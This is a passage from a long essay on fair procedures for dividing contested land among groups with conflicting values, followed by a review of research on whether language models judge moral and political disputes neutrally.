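Ozkes and Sanver suggest a weaker kind of equality, in which each option wins under the same number of possible combinations of ballots. Two voters who disagree about three options could break their ties in a cycle, with *a* beating *b*, *b* beating *c* and *c* beating *a*. Each option is then favoured in one possible tie. This offers some reassurance before anyone votes, but if the actual dispute is between *a* and *b*, the supporters of *b* always lose.

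A lottery avoids this. *Self-Equivalent Voting Rules* (2025) examines one in which every voter has the same chance of making the whole decision alone. The paper shows that a society using this lottery to decide whether to replace it would choose to keep it, which is an unusual property. Whoever won the draw to choose a new rule would want to make the original decision alone, so everyone's chance of making it would be the same as before.

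The hedonist and the preservationist would each have an even chance. If all 9,000 people put their names in a hat, the chance that a hedonist wins is two in three, a member of the observant two in nine, and a preservationist one in nine. This treats people and options alike, but equal shares per person would have guaranteed the observant the land they need, and under the lottery they will probably get nothing. Drawing a group instead of a person would raise their chance from 22 to 33 per cent, so the earlier question of whether to count people or groups is still open.

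### What happens if the talks fail

The groups could avoid gambling by bargaining until they reach a division they all accept. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a formula for a fair bargain. For each possible division, it multiplies together each side's gain over what it would have without a deal, then picks the division with the largest product.

Suppose two parties are dividing one unit of something and each values its share in proportion to its size. The first gets *x* and the second gets 1 − *x*. If both would get nothing without a deal, the product of their gains is *x*(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.5, so they split the unit evenly. If the first party would have 0.4 without a deal and the second would still have nothing, the product is (*x* − 0.4)(1 − *x*), which is largest at *x* = 0.7, so the first party gets 70 per cent and the second gets 30. Each gains 0.3 from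 the deal, so the formula gives them equal gains but preserves the first party's initial advantage.

Nash's formula has the advantage that the judge doesn't have to compare how strongly the parties feel, for example whether a believer's joy in a finished temple is greater than a bather's joy in a warm pool. If the first party scores its share out of 100 instead of out of 1, every product becomes 100 times larger, so the same division still has the largest product.

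But the judge needs to know what would happen without a deal, which raises the problem Raz found with baselines. The table shows the results of the formula for the three groups, assuming that each group values land in proportion to the land's area and that the observant have no use for more than 200 square kilometres.

| If the talks fail | Hedonists | Observant | Preservationists |
|---|---|---|---|
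| A neighbouring country takes all the land | 350 | 200 | 350 |
| The groups fight, and expect to end up with 400, 120 and 50 | 525 | 200 | 175 |
| Anyone may build, so the first two groups take 700 and 200 | 700 | 200 | 0 |
| The law keeps the land empty | 0 | 0 | 900 |

In the last two cases there is nothing to bargain over, because the default already gives somebody everything the others want. Nash's formula divides only what people gain by agreeing. It doesn't account for whether the default is just, so an unjust default leads to an unjust bargain.

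A party can also make the default worse on purpose. Forethought imagines Alice, who doesn't care about animals, threatening to mistreat large numbers of them unless Bob, who does, hands over resources. Whatever Bob does, he will probably think the world would have been better without her. Similarly, the hedonists could threaten to burn the forest. One remedy is to ignore threats when measuring what happens without a deal, but then somebody has to decide which plans count as threats. A hedonist who plans to clear trees for a golf course would do the forest just as much damage without threatening anyone.

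The timing of an agreement also matters. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) considers deals that people might make before artificial general intelligence (AGI) transforms the economy. In one example, the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1, and both countries value every tenfold increase equally. Each would then prefer any guaranteed amount above 100 units to the gamble, so both would do much better with an even split of about 5,000 each. But once the United States had a 99 per cent chance of winning, it would refuse anything below about 91 per cent of the total.

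This is the most attractive version of bargaining because real uncertainty partly replaces Rawls's veil of ignorance, so nobody has to pretend not to know who they are. But it only helps people who are uncertain about the same thing, and the observant and the preservationists know how many hedonists there are.

### An equal say for each value system

Another procedure is to score every option by each value system and add up the scores. But value systems have no common unit, so a system that scores in thousands will always outweigh one that scores in single figures.

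Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical Normalization Methods in Interpersonal and Intertheoretic Comparisons*, look for a fair way to rescale the scores. They mainly discuss one person who is unsure which moral theory is right, but the same methods apply to several people who disagree. They aim to give theories an "equal say", so that if someone is equally confident in two theories, both have equal influence on what that person does.

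One method equalises ranges by rescaling scores so that every system has the same distance between its best and worst options. Another equalises variances. The variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and dividing the scores by its square root, the standard deviation, makes it 1 for every system. The two methods can disagree. Suppose one system scores options A, B, C and D at 10, 1, 0 and 0, and another scores them at 0, 10, 10 and 0. If the rescaled scores are added with equal weight for each system, B wins when ranges are equalised and A wins when variances are equalised.

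Both ranges are already 10, so equalising them changes nothing and B wins with 11 points. Equalising the variances instead makes A win. The first system has a mean of 2.75, and the squared distances from it add up to 70.75, which gives a variance of 17.69 and a standard deviation of 4.21. The second has a mean of 5, a variance of 25 and a standard deviation of 5. Dividing each score by its system's standard deviation gives A 10 ÷ 4.21 = 2.38 and B 1 ÷ 4.21 + 10 ÷ 5 = 2.24.

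Deleting D, which both systems score at zero, raises the first system's standard deviation to 4.50 and lowers the second's to 4.71. A then scores 10 ÷ 4.50 = 2.22, and B scores 1 ÷ 4.50 + 10 ÷ 4.71 = 2.34.

| Option | Equal ranges | Equal variances | Equal variances without D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | **2.38** | 2.22 |
| B | **11** | 2.24 | **2.34** |
| C | 10 | 2.00 | 2.12 |
| D | 0 | 0 | – |

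The winner has changed because of an option that nobody wanted. A and B are as good as before, but the second system's scores are now less spread out, so the method stretches them more.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues still prefer variance, and they have a good argument against range. Sophie is 99 per cent confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She gives the other 1 per cent to a theory that absolutely forbids lying. She could save her family from a murderer by lying. If both theories have the same range, a single lie is as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so Sophie has to tell the truth. Equal ranges give too much influence to any system that sorts everything into the permitted and the forbidden. An arbiter who used them could hand most decisions to the strictest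 of the observant.

They also argue that a theory's influence on a decision is its distance from a theory that is indifferent between all options, since an indifferent theory has no influence. Giving theories equal influence then means equalizing their variances if distance is measured in a straight line, or their ranges if it is measured by the single largest gap. They think the straight line is more natural but admit it isn't obviously correct, and a hedonist with a stake in the result could reasonably ask why geometry is relevant.

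Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to set the scales once, across every decision a person might ever face, rather than separately for each decision. This may solve the deletion problem, because deleting D from one menu then makes hardly any difference. But they need to know how likely each possible menu was from the start, and for that they use the person's prior probabilities. An arbiter who expects many disputes about worship and few about forests will therefore scale the systems differently from one who expects the opposite. Bengio and colleagues' predictor had a similar weakness, since it was only as neutral as its prior was even.

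People can also misreport their scores. According to *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, every way of rescaling that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one party dictate is vulnerable to lying, including Nash's formula. For example, if a neighbouring country would take the land if talks failed, the observant would have got 300 square kilometres instead of 200 by pretending to need 300.

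The methods sometimes agree. If each group scores the three rules for equal shares by how much useful land it gets, and each group counts once, both the range and variance methods choose equal land per person. With ranges set to 1, that rule scores 2.00, against 1.66 for land per group and 1.35 for satisfaction. Even so, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues themselves raise the objection that one can be unfair to a person but not to a theory. If that is right, the 6,000 hedonists would deserve a say, but it is hard to see why hedonism would deserve one equal to any other theory's.

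### Trading on moral differences

Voting and rescaling both need someone to fix the rules in advance, but two people can trade without a third party. *Moral Trade* (Ord 2015) describes Victoria, who is a vegetarian for the sake of animals, and Paul, who eats meat but gives a tenth of his income to fight poverty. They agree that she will give 1 per cent of her income to the same cause as long as he gives up meat. Both think the trade makes the world better, and neither has had to change their moral views.

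Even people who are directly opposed can trade. If Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a gun rights charity and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control, their gifts would more or less cancel out. They can instead send all $2,000 to Oxfam, which they both like. In 2012 a website called Repledge was going to arrange such trades between donors to the two main American parties, but it closed before any went through, presumably over legal questions.

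Moral trade comes closer than anything else here to doing without a standard. No third party compares the two value systems, and the trade happens only if neither side thinks it makes things worse. For instance, suppose each group starts with 300 square kilometres. The observant have 100 to spare and would love the hedonists' resort to close on the day of rest, so they offer the 100 in exchange for the closure. The observant get the day of rest they wanted, and if the resort produces pleasure in proportion to its area and its opening days, the hedonists go from 300 units of pleasure to 400 × 6⁄7, or about 343.

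The trade does not benefit the preservationists, because the observant had no use for those 100 square kilometres and might well have left them wild. Ord recognises that a trade can make things worse by the standards of people outside it, just as a factory can harm people who never buy its products. He thinks such harm is very unlikely to outweigh the benefits if people of all views trade enough. That is plausible for a whole society, where people outside one deal are parties to the next, but it is less reassuring for a group of 1,000 with nothing the others want except its land.

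Trades also depend on trust. Paul has to believe that Victoria wouldn't have given the money anyway, which she may not know herself. The prospect of payment can also create bad behaviour. Someone who thinks animals don't matter might start eating meat so that a vegetarian will pay him to stop, and the hedonists might open on the day of rest mainly to be paid to close.

People with similar values often find it harder to make a deal than people with different values. Forethought gives the example of Annie and Bob, who both care about worship but worship different gods, and Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment. Annie can probably find more to trade with Claudia than with Bob, since one act can't honour both gods. In the land dispute, the hedonists and the preservationists have the same difficulty, because both want as much land as they can get.

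Most importantly, people can only trade what they already have. Somebody gave each group its 300 square kilometres before trading started. Even equal starting shares may not be enough. In the 1990s the Russian government gave every citizen an equal voucher for a share of the national wealth. Forethought recounts that most people, struggling with hyperinflation and unfamiliar with shares, sold theirs almost at once for very little, and a few insiders became very rich.

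### Going separate ways

If the groups can't reach a deal, they could stop trying to share a society. Nozick ends his defence of a minimal state in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) with "A Framework for Utopia", in which people are free to found whatever communities they like and the state only protects their rights. Essential Scholars' *The Essential Robert Nozick* (2023) explains that he thinks people and their relationships are so varied that there is probably no single best pattern for society, and that if there were, it is very unlikely that anybody could design it. He concludes that the most we can reasonably hope for is a framework in which everyone can join the associations that suit them.

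According to Reason's review of *Anarchy, State and Utopia*, Nozick presents the minimal state as the framework rational utopians would choose. This framework has a good claim to be neutral because it doesn't list approved ways of life. Religiously observant people could live by revealed law and hedonists could build a resort, even if each group thought the other was wasting its time.

The framework binds everybody on the land, though, including people who never agreed to it. Its defenders can say it imposes little on them, as long as anyone can leave a community they dislike. But suppose the 2,000 observant have pooled their ten hectares each in a common trust, and 500 of them want to go. If they take their shares with them, the town loses a quarter of its land, and the people who stay may no longer be able to live as they wish. If they have to give up their shares, many won't be able to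 afford to leave. And a child who has studied only scripture may not know there is anywhere else to go.

*Has Nozick Failed to Give Us Utopia?* reports the political theorist Chandran Kukathas's argument that a state which guarantees the right of exit has to settle further questions, and that taxes to pay for even a minimal state might destroy communities that produce little surplus. He concludes that anarchy would suit Nozick's utopia better. But without a state, a community can lock its gates to keep its members in.

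Separation works well for people whose conception of the good concerns only life on their own side of the border, but it is harder to apply to people who care how others live. To the observant family who think the revealed law binds everyone, a resort across the river is as offensive as a resort next door. The preservationists object to dividing the forest at all, yet they would have to allow bulldozers on the other side of the border. Separation would require both groups to accept that what lies beyond the border is none of their business, and they deny this.

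Supporters of separation can reply that no arrangement could give all these people what they want, since the family and the hedonists can't both control the resort. That is true, and it is a good reason to prefer separation to most alternatives, but separation still isn't neutral between people who want to be left alone and people who don't want to leave others alone.

### A bet on moral philosophy

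Some disagreements about value might have a right answer that nobody has found yet. The parties could agree now to divide things according to that answer, whatever it turns out to be. Forethought describes a deal in which Adam pays Annie if extensive AI reflection concludes that moral realism is roughly correct, and Annie pays Adam if it doesn't. Moral realism is the view that there are moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks. Annie wants the deal because she is more motivated to do good if such facts exist, so she most wants money in that case.

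Such deals can benefit both sides. In another example, Ava thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a certain moral theory is right, and that resources would do 100 times as much good if it is. Ben values resources the same whether or not the theory is right. Both start with 50 units. Ben promises Ava all 50 of his units if the theory turns out to be right, in return for 6 of hers if it doesn't. His expected holding rises from 50 to 50.4, while the good that Ava expects to do rises from 545 to about 1,040.

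Annie and Adam need someone to settle the bet, and Forethought thinks an AI could do it. An AI has no personal relationship with them, people may be able to inspect its biases more easily than a human's, and it may have a record of answering similar questions fairly. They would choose a model from a developer they both roughly trust, agree on the exact question and the date, and have the model pass tests of fairness and rigour. The model could also declare the bet void. Forethought points out that they would have to negotiate the choice of model and prompt.

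Most of the dispute may end up in that negotiation. Forethought's earlier work lists choices that anyone who reflects on their values has to make: how to resolve contradictions, how much weight to give first intuitions compared with simplicity, which arguments to find persuasive, and how far from their starting point they are willing to go. There may be a correct way to make these choices if realism is true, but if it isn't, there seems to be no reason to follow someone else's method rather than your own. So Annie and Adam would have to pick a method of reflection before they know whether a correct one exists, which is close to the question they are betting on.

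Adam and Annie can still bet if they both suspect the chosen model is biased. When both think it is 70 per cent likely to favour realism, Adam can pay Annie $30 if it does and she can pay him $70 if it doesn't, and on average neither loses. These odds adjust for a bias they both recognise, but they don't make the model's answer more informative. Annie wanted the money in a world where moral facts exist. If the model would favour realism whether or not realism is true, whether she wins doesn't depend on whether moral facts exist.

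Two people can agree to accept what AI reflection concludes, because nobody else has to join in. An arbiter who proposes to divide the 900 square kilometres that way would also affect people who haven't agreed to the method. Forethought expects that some people will accept only reflection that can't depart from certain starting beliefs, such as environmentalism or religious views. The observant may think that someone who doesn't accept the revelation will still be mistaken after a million years of reflection. The hedonists would think a method that starts from revelation is just as rigged.

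People might also regret a deal, so Forethought suggests that the parties could let some future model cancel it if it was badly conceived. The model would have to distinguish a real mistake from ordinary regret at losing, and Forethought asks who would do this and by what standard. A safer proposal is to cap what anyone can stake at perhaps 10 per cent of their future resources. This limits the damage without anyone having to judge the reasoning behind the deal, though somebody still has to choose the limit.

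### Choosing a procedure

Each procedure treats certain things alike and leaves other things for somebody to choose.

| Procedure | What it treats alike | What somebody still has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Hearing both sides | The parties' right to speak | Who is a party, and who decides afterwards |
| Voting | Voters and options, except in some ties | Who votes, on what, and how to break ties |
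| Lottery | Voters' chances, and options | Whether to draw a person or a group |
| Nash bargaining | Gains over the default | The default, and what counts as a threat |
| Equal say | The spread of each system's scores | How to measure spread, and over which options |
| Moral trade | Each trader's power to refuse | Who owns what at the start |
| Separation | Communities' freedom from each other | Borders, and the terms for leaving |
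| A bet on reflection | The parties' expected gains, at odds they both accept | The model, the question and the method of reflection |

Choosing a procedure is a more modest task than deciding which way of life is best, and people who disagree about God can sometimes agree on one. An arbiter with no stake could count the votes, hold the money and check the borders. But the three groups already know their numbers and the legal status of the land, so they can work out the likely result of each procedure. The hedonists will want every person to have a vote. If the law keeps the land empty, the preservationists will want to bargain, because they can refuse every offer and keep the forest. The observant would be happy to separate as long as they get their 200 square kilometres. They could all draw lots to choose between the procedures, but they would first have to agree whether to give equal chances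 to the three groups or to the 9,000 individuals.

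## Does removing the stake remove the side? Evidence from language models

Before agreeing to draw lots, the three groups might want advice from someone who knows all the facts and wants none of the land. Roderick Firth described such a figure in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). His ideal observer knows every non-moral fact, can vividly imagine how everyone involved would feel, and is disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise a normal person. On Firth's account, to call an action right is to say that any such observer would approve of it.

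The philosopher Richard Brandt objected in 1955 that two observers could meet all these conditions and still react differently to the same case. An ideal observer would know how much land the wolves need and what a day at the resort feels like, but Firth's conditions don't determine how much an untouched forest matters compared with a day's pleasure. Requiring the observer to be otherwise normal doesn't settle this either, since normal people weigh these things differently.

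Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu applied the idea to AI in *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (2018). They proposed a program that would be disinterested, consistent and better informed than any human, but would take its moral criteria from its user. A believer and a hedonist would get different advice from the same program. This suits an adviser better than an arbiter, who has to give both of them the same answer.

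### A view from everywhere

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, suggests that language models might judge by a standard of their own that belongs to no particular group. These models learn by predicting text that includes laws, sermons, novels and personal testimony from people in very different positions. A model has no class, nationality or childhood, and loses nothing when taxes rise. Rawls tried to make people impartial by hiding their identities from them. Neuman thinks a model might become impartial in the opposite way, by combining many identities into a "view from everywhere".

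He gives four possible explanations for models' impartial-sounding answers, and he doesn't claim that the first is correct. A model might reason as Rawls hoped, ignoring people's identities, protecting basic liberties and giving priority to the worst off. It might produce a rough average of the positions in its training text. It might repeat the views of the people who write most of that text, such as English-speaking academics, lawyers and journalists. Or it might have learned to talk about fairness and inclusion during post-training, when developers use examples and feedback to shape how a model behaves. Any of these could explain why a model recommended a larger reserve for the preservationists.

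Neuman proposes tests to tell them apart. Researchers would give a model the same dilemma with no assigned identity, as a rich or poor person, and without telling it which position it will occupy. In some versions it would have an equal chance of being each person. The equal chance matters because someone in that position may reasonably maximise the average, which can lead to a different choice from giving priority to the worst off, as it did with the rules for dividing the land.

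Other tests would use invented peoples, the Orins, Belans and Taves, so that the model couldn't rely on training data about real groups. If its decision changed when researchers replaced the invented names with real ones and kept the facts the same, it would be responding to the names. Neuman also wants to compare finished models with base models, which have had no post-training, to find out where any impartiality comes from.

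The abstract of the paper's second draft promises data from people, base models and finished models, but the draft reports no figures. Even good results would not settle the harder question, because a strict hedonist who counts everyone's pleasure equally would treat the Orins and the Belans exactly alike and pass most of these tests while siding with hedonism. Neuman accepts that there is no neutral way to correct a model's training text by adding neglected traditions, because somebody must decide how much each counts. He also warns that a model could gain something like a stake if it became an agent with lasting goals and a role in an organisation.

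### How models judge everyday quarrels

Several other researchers have measured the values that models apply to moral conflicts by using a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, gave three models 1,000 cases from early 2025 that had divided the forum's readers. Judging alone, GPT-4.1 found the person who posted the story not at fault in 79 per cent of cases in one run and 85 per cent in another. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so in about 55 per cent and Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 51 per cent. GPT-4.1 and Gemini gave the same verdict in only 54 per cent of cases. None of the models had anything to gain, yet the verdict would often have depended on which one a person asked.

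The models also gave different kinds of reasons. GPT-4.1 appealed more often to personal autonomy, consent and boundaries, while Claude and Gemini put more weight on empathy and constructive dialogue.

Differences between models show that at least some of them are not following a shared neutral standard. Models can also agree with each other and still differ from people. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compared ten models with 51,776 human judgments on 1,618 dilemmas from the same forum. The models matched people well when nearly everyone agreed. When people split almost evenly, the share of GPT models' answers that called the behaviour acceptable differed from the human share by about 34 percentage points, because the models tended to give the same verdict repeatedly.

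The ten values that models mentioned most made up 81.6 per cent of their value mentions, compared with 35.2 per cent for the ten that people mentioned most. Nine values were on both lists, so the models mostly overused popular values. Autonomy accounted for 22.3 per cent of the models' mentions and 5.5 per cent of people's. The observant, who don't share Raz's high regard for autonomy, would have reason to worry about a judge that brings it up four times as often as ordinary people do. But the people in this comparison all used one English-language forum, which doesn't represent humanity as a whole. Russo and colleagues also changed the models' behaviour considerably by prompting them with values that people raise on each topic, which improved alignment with human judgments by 64.3 per cent.

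Models that favour autonomy in one test may not favour it in another. *Geometry of Values* (2026) made GPT-5-mini choose between conflicting values, and the model picked justice over autonomy in about 70 per cent of cases. *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* (2026) examined the values behind third options that people and models proposed for resolving dilemmas. In dilemmas where the model acted as an adviser, freedom was the value behind 6 per cent of the people's proposals, 2.7 per cent of GPT-5's and 1.3 per cent of Llama 3.3's.

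The tests use different definitions and models, which may partly explain their conflicting results. But *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) found that priorities also shift within the same model. In concrete conflicts, ten models tended to rank personal and practical values higher, and abstract, society-wide values lower, than they did in a general questionnaire. An arbiter's answers to a questionnaire about its values may therefore poorly predict its rulings.

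In medicine, the models' values look less unusual. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested models on 50 clinical dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable recommendations. Most models' priorities fell within the range found among a panel of American physicians. But each model decided very consistently, even in cases that sharply divided the physicians. A patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can look for another, but that is harder if every clinic uses the same model. A judge's lean likewise matters much more when there is no other judge to turn to.

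### The same case in another language

A neutral judge shouldn't change its verdict because somebody translated the case. Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *One Model, Many Morals*, tested 13 openly available models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish, and found that their verdicts changed with the language. One set of dilemmas came with judgments collected from speakers of each language. On a measure where 1 means perfect agreement with the majority of those speakers, the models scored 0.75 in English, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi.

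Their reasons varied less. The best-performing model, Qwen-3.5-27B, was examined more closely, and utilitarian reasoning, which judges actions by their effects on welfare, was its most common kind in every language except Hindi, where duty-based reasoning was. Appeals to God's commands made up no more than 3 per cent of the reasoning in any of the six languages. This suggests that religiously observant people would have to bring up God's commands themselves. It doesn't show that the model would ignore revelation in a dispute about revealed law, because everyday dilemmas seldom depend on revelation.

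Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the effect of the dilemma's language from that of the language in which the model explained its verdict. Across 13 models in English and Chinese, the language of the explanation accounted for about twice as much of the variation as the language of the dilemma. An arbiter that heard each group in its own language could therefore still favour one side by reasoning only in English.

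Some leanings do persist across languages. GPT-5-mini preferred justice to autonomy at about the same rate in all five languages that *Geometry of Values* tested. Instructions could usually reverse this preference, though they worked less well in Hindi. That gives people some control over a model's standard, but they still have to choose which instructions to give.

### Before and after post-training

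Comparing models at different stages of training helps with Neuman's question about where a standard comes from. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) found that base models, which have only been trained to predict ordinary text, already had separate internal representations of several kinds of moral concern. Post-training changed some of these representations, in ways that differed between model families.

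Developers can also change a model's values without meaning to. In *Helpfulness Hurts* (2026), researchers took a small Llama model that had been trained on texts about compassion, then trained one copy further to be helpful and another to write code. On a test of moral reasoning about animals, the copy trained on code scored 32 percentage points higher in English and 26 points higher in other languages. If the arbiter had to decide whether to clear the forest to spare its animals, its ruling might depend on whether its developers had last trained it to be helpful or to write code.

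The choice of topics in the training data matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), a small Qwen model's preferences were roughly two to three times as strong on questions its training data covered as on other questions.

These results give some support to two of Neuman's explanations together, since the training text supplies a moral outlook and post-training strengthens parts of it. They don't rule out that larger models do some Rawlsian reasoning. But if ordinary choices about training data can move a model's values this far, having no stake is not enough to determine them.

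### The Habermas Machine

An AI might avoid relying on its own values if it only helped people find words they could all accept. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). They called their system the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who wrote about what makes public discussion fair.

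People in Britain, in small groups, each wrote down their opinion on a political question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. A language model drafted possible statements for the group, and a second model predicted how each member would rank them. The system counted these predicted rankings as votes and showed the group the winner. Members criticised it, and the system used their criticisms to write a new version. More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the system's statements to those of human mediators 56 per cent of the time, and groups were less divided afterwards.

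This is encouraging because the people supplied the opinions and could object to the result. But the designers chose the standard, which was predicted support under a particular way of counting votes. As with Stray's equal approval, people who agree on a statement may still disagree about who should get the land.

Later experiments had models deliberate with each other instead. When Sachdeva and van Nuenen's models disagreed about a quarrel, each received the other's reasons and could change its verdict, for up to four rounds. GPT-4.1 rarely did. When paired with Gemini, it changed its verdict in six cases out of 1,000, while Gemini changed its verdict in 412. But when the models answered in turn, GPT-4.1 readily adopted the verdict given just before its own. So the order of answering could influence the verdict, much as the order of voting could decide between the three rules for dividing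 the land. Agreement among several judges with no stake may show only which of them is least likely to change its verdict.

### Thirty questions in thirty words

Most public argument about whether AI takes sides is about party politics. In June 2026 the Washington Post published a test of the models behind several chatbots, using questions from an earlier study. *These Are the Most (and Least) Biased AI Models* (Shibu, 2025) reports that the earlier study asked 24 models about 30 political issues and collected over 180,000 of Americans' judgments of the answers.

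The Post told each model to answer in at most 30 words, and a reporter checked whether the answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. Schaul's *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's model gave only left-leaning arguments in 80 per cent of its answers and only right-leaning arguments once. It endorsed, for example, higher taxes on the wealthy and an end to the electoral college. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* puts DeepSeek's figure at 70 per cent and reports that Google's Gemini presented both sides in 93 per cent of its answers.

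*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, an article on the forum LessWrong, repeats the test with two of the models and then changes the conditions. The table shows the percentage of answers with only left-leaning arguments. The first row gives the Post's own figures.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's test | 80.0 | 43.3 |
| No word limit | 62.0 | 16.7 |
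| No instructions about style at all | 34.0 | 9.3 |
| No such instructions, and no fringe questions | 15.8 | 0 |

A model limited to 30 words has little room to present a second view. The Post also instructed the models not to give "the essay" a title, and that wording may also have mattered, since people usually write essays to argue for something. The last row includes only questions where at least 30 per cent of Democrats favour the left-leaning answer and at least 30 per cent of Republicans favour the right-leaning one. This excludes questions such as whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources.

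This doesn't remove the lean. When stronger models graded the remaining answers as a whole, they placed 67.4 per cent of GPT-5.5's at least slightly left of centre, though only 10.5 per cent were solidly left. An answer can mention both sides and still clearly favour one. Claude did better on this measure, with 81.1 per cent of its answers evenhanded.

The 30 per cent rule is reasonable for American politics, but applying it means deciding in advance which disagreements have two sides. Gemini gave arguments both for and against military conquest, so by the Post's measure it was the most neutral model on that question. Many people would think worse of it for that. The rule would also exclude the preservationists from most national debates.

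### 148,000 texts about Swedish politics

A team led by Chalmers University of Technology got a very different result before Sweden's September 2026 election. For *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) took 107 policy proposals, mostly from online guides that match voters with parties. They combined each proposal with 77 writing tasks, such as a speech or a letter, and worded each request neutrally, positively and negatively. Six models received 24,717 requests each, or 148,302 in total. Another model classified the resulting texts as for, against or balanced. Human coders have not finished checking a sample of its classifications.

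With neutral wording, GPT wrote mostly balanced texts on 77 of the 107 proposals. Grok wrote mostly one-sided texts in favour of 50 proposals, and DeepSeek did so for 38. No model wrote mostly against any proposal. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) quotes Bruinsma as concluding that one can't say the models support any party.

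Both tests may have measured ChatGPT's model correctly. The Swedish texts could run to several paragraphs, which leaves room for balance. The request also mattered, because the Post asked a model which policy was right, while the Swedish team asked it to write something about a proposal. A model willing to help with almost any piece of writing will tend to support whatever is proposed. The five models other than Grok leaned towards introducing a third legal gender, with an average score of 0.83 on a scale from −2 to 2, and towards repealing Sweden's Gender Recognition Act, with an average of 0.79. These proposals are politically opposed, so the scores partly measure helpfulness.

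The comparison with parties can also be distorted by how strongly each party words its answers. The voter guides score every party −2, −1, 1 or 2 on each proposal, never zero. A perfectly balanced model that always scores zero would be an average distance of 2 from a party that always answers ±2, but only 1 from a party that always answers ±1. It would look twice as close to the milder party without having taken its side on anything. All six models came out closest to the Social Democrats, but none of the differences between parties was statistically significant, and the strength of the parties' answers could explain part of the pattern.

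The results also depend on where the political centre is. Suppose we score views on public health care from 0, where the state pays for nothing, to 10, where it pays for everything. If the two main parties stand at 3 and 7 in one country and at 7 and 9 in another, the midpoints are 5 and 8. A model that recommends 6.5 is then left of centre in the first country and right of centre in the second. Bruinsma and colleagues note that a similar study in the United States found every model closer to the Democrats, and suggest that Sweden's more left-leaning politics helps explain the contrast.

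The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports on another design, in which models had to agree or disagree with statements from Danish candidate tests. Forcing this choice can reveal a preference that a model would normally balance with other views. The task is less like ordinary chatbot use but more like the work of an arbiter, who eventually has to choose.

All six models did the same tasks, so it is harder to attribute Grok's difference from the others to the method. Grok was much more willing to support making health and school staff report undocumented migrants, scoring 1.22 while the others averaged −0.03. Moa Johansson, one of the researchers, connects results like this to Elon Musk's stated wish that Grok should share more of his political views. A model that has no stake in a dispute can apparently still reflect the preferences of an owner who does.

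### Official definitions of neutrality

Governments and companies have adopted their own definitions of neutrality. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in July 2025, language models bought by federal agencies should be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and must not favour diversity, equity and inclusion, which the order describes as an ideological dogma. A supporter of those policies would be unlikely to call this definition neutral.

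OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) states the goal of a ChatGPT that has no political bias in any direction, stays objective by default and leaves the user in control. Particle.news' *OpenAI Says GPT-5 Cuts Political Bias by 30% in Internal Tests* describes the company's test as about 500 prompts covering 100 topics, with each topic worded from five political perspectives. An automated grader looks for answers that dismiss the user's view, escalate charged language, express a political opinion as the model's own, cover one side more than another or refuse without good reason. In November 2025, Anthropic published a test that gives its models pairs of requests from opposing political sides and compares how well they help with each.

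Anthropic's test resembles Patten's neutrality of treatment because it compares the help each side gets, not how many people are convinced. Tests like these can catch a model that argues well for one party and poorly for the other, but they only check whether it is fair between positions in current politics. A model could treat Democrats and Republicans alike and still assume that health and comfort matter more than obedience to God.

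US Vice President JD Vance complained about something like this in a speech in Alabama on 1 December 2026. He said that the creators of nearly every powerful model, with the possible exception of Musk, are "extremely secular in their religious views and extremely progressive in their politics". webindia123's *US VP Vance accuses AI developers of pushing "extremely" progressive, secular views* (2026) also quotes him as saying that, without accountability, these creators will build their worldview into every response. *The Right's "Liberal Bias" Con Is Alive and Well* (Molloy, 2026) objects that Musk is the one developer who has been caught doing this. The Swedish results give that objection some support.

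Vance's complaint about secularism deserves a better test than it has had. In Farid and colleagues' study, models rarely appealed to God's commands. That fits his description of their answers, but it doesn't show that developers put their own beliefs into those answers. Models learn much of their moral outlook from ordinary text, and developers sometimes fail to give a model the values they want. The right-wing site Gab says it built its model, Arya, with Christian values, yet in the Post's test Arya gave a left-leaning argument 12 times as often as a right-leaning one.

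### From these models to every judge

If having no stake were enough to make a judge neutral, these models would not favour different values in the same cases or change their verdicts with the language. The experiments therefore count strongly against that idea, but they don't establish that every possible judge must take a side. Most of these models learned from overlapping text and went through similar post-training, so they may share faults that a different design would avoid. Bengio and colleagues' predictor, for instance, would record moral claims as things people have said and would not learn to give answers that human raters like.

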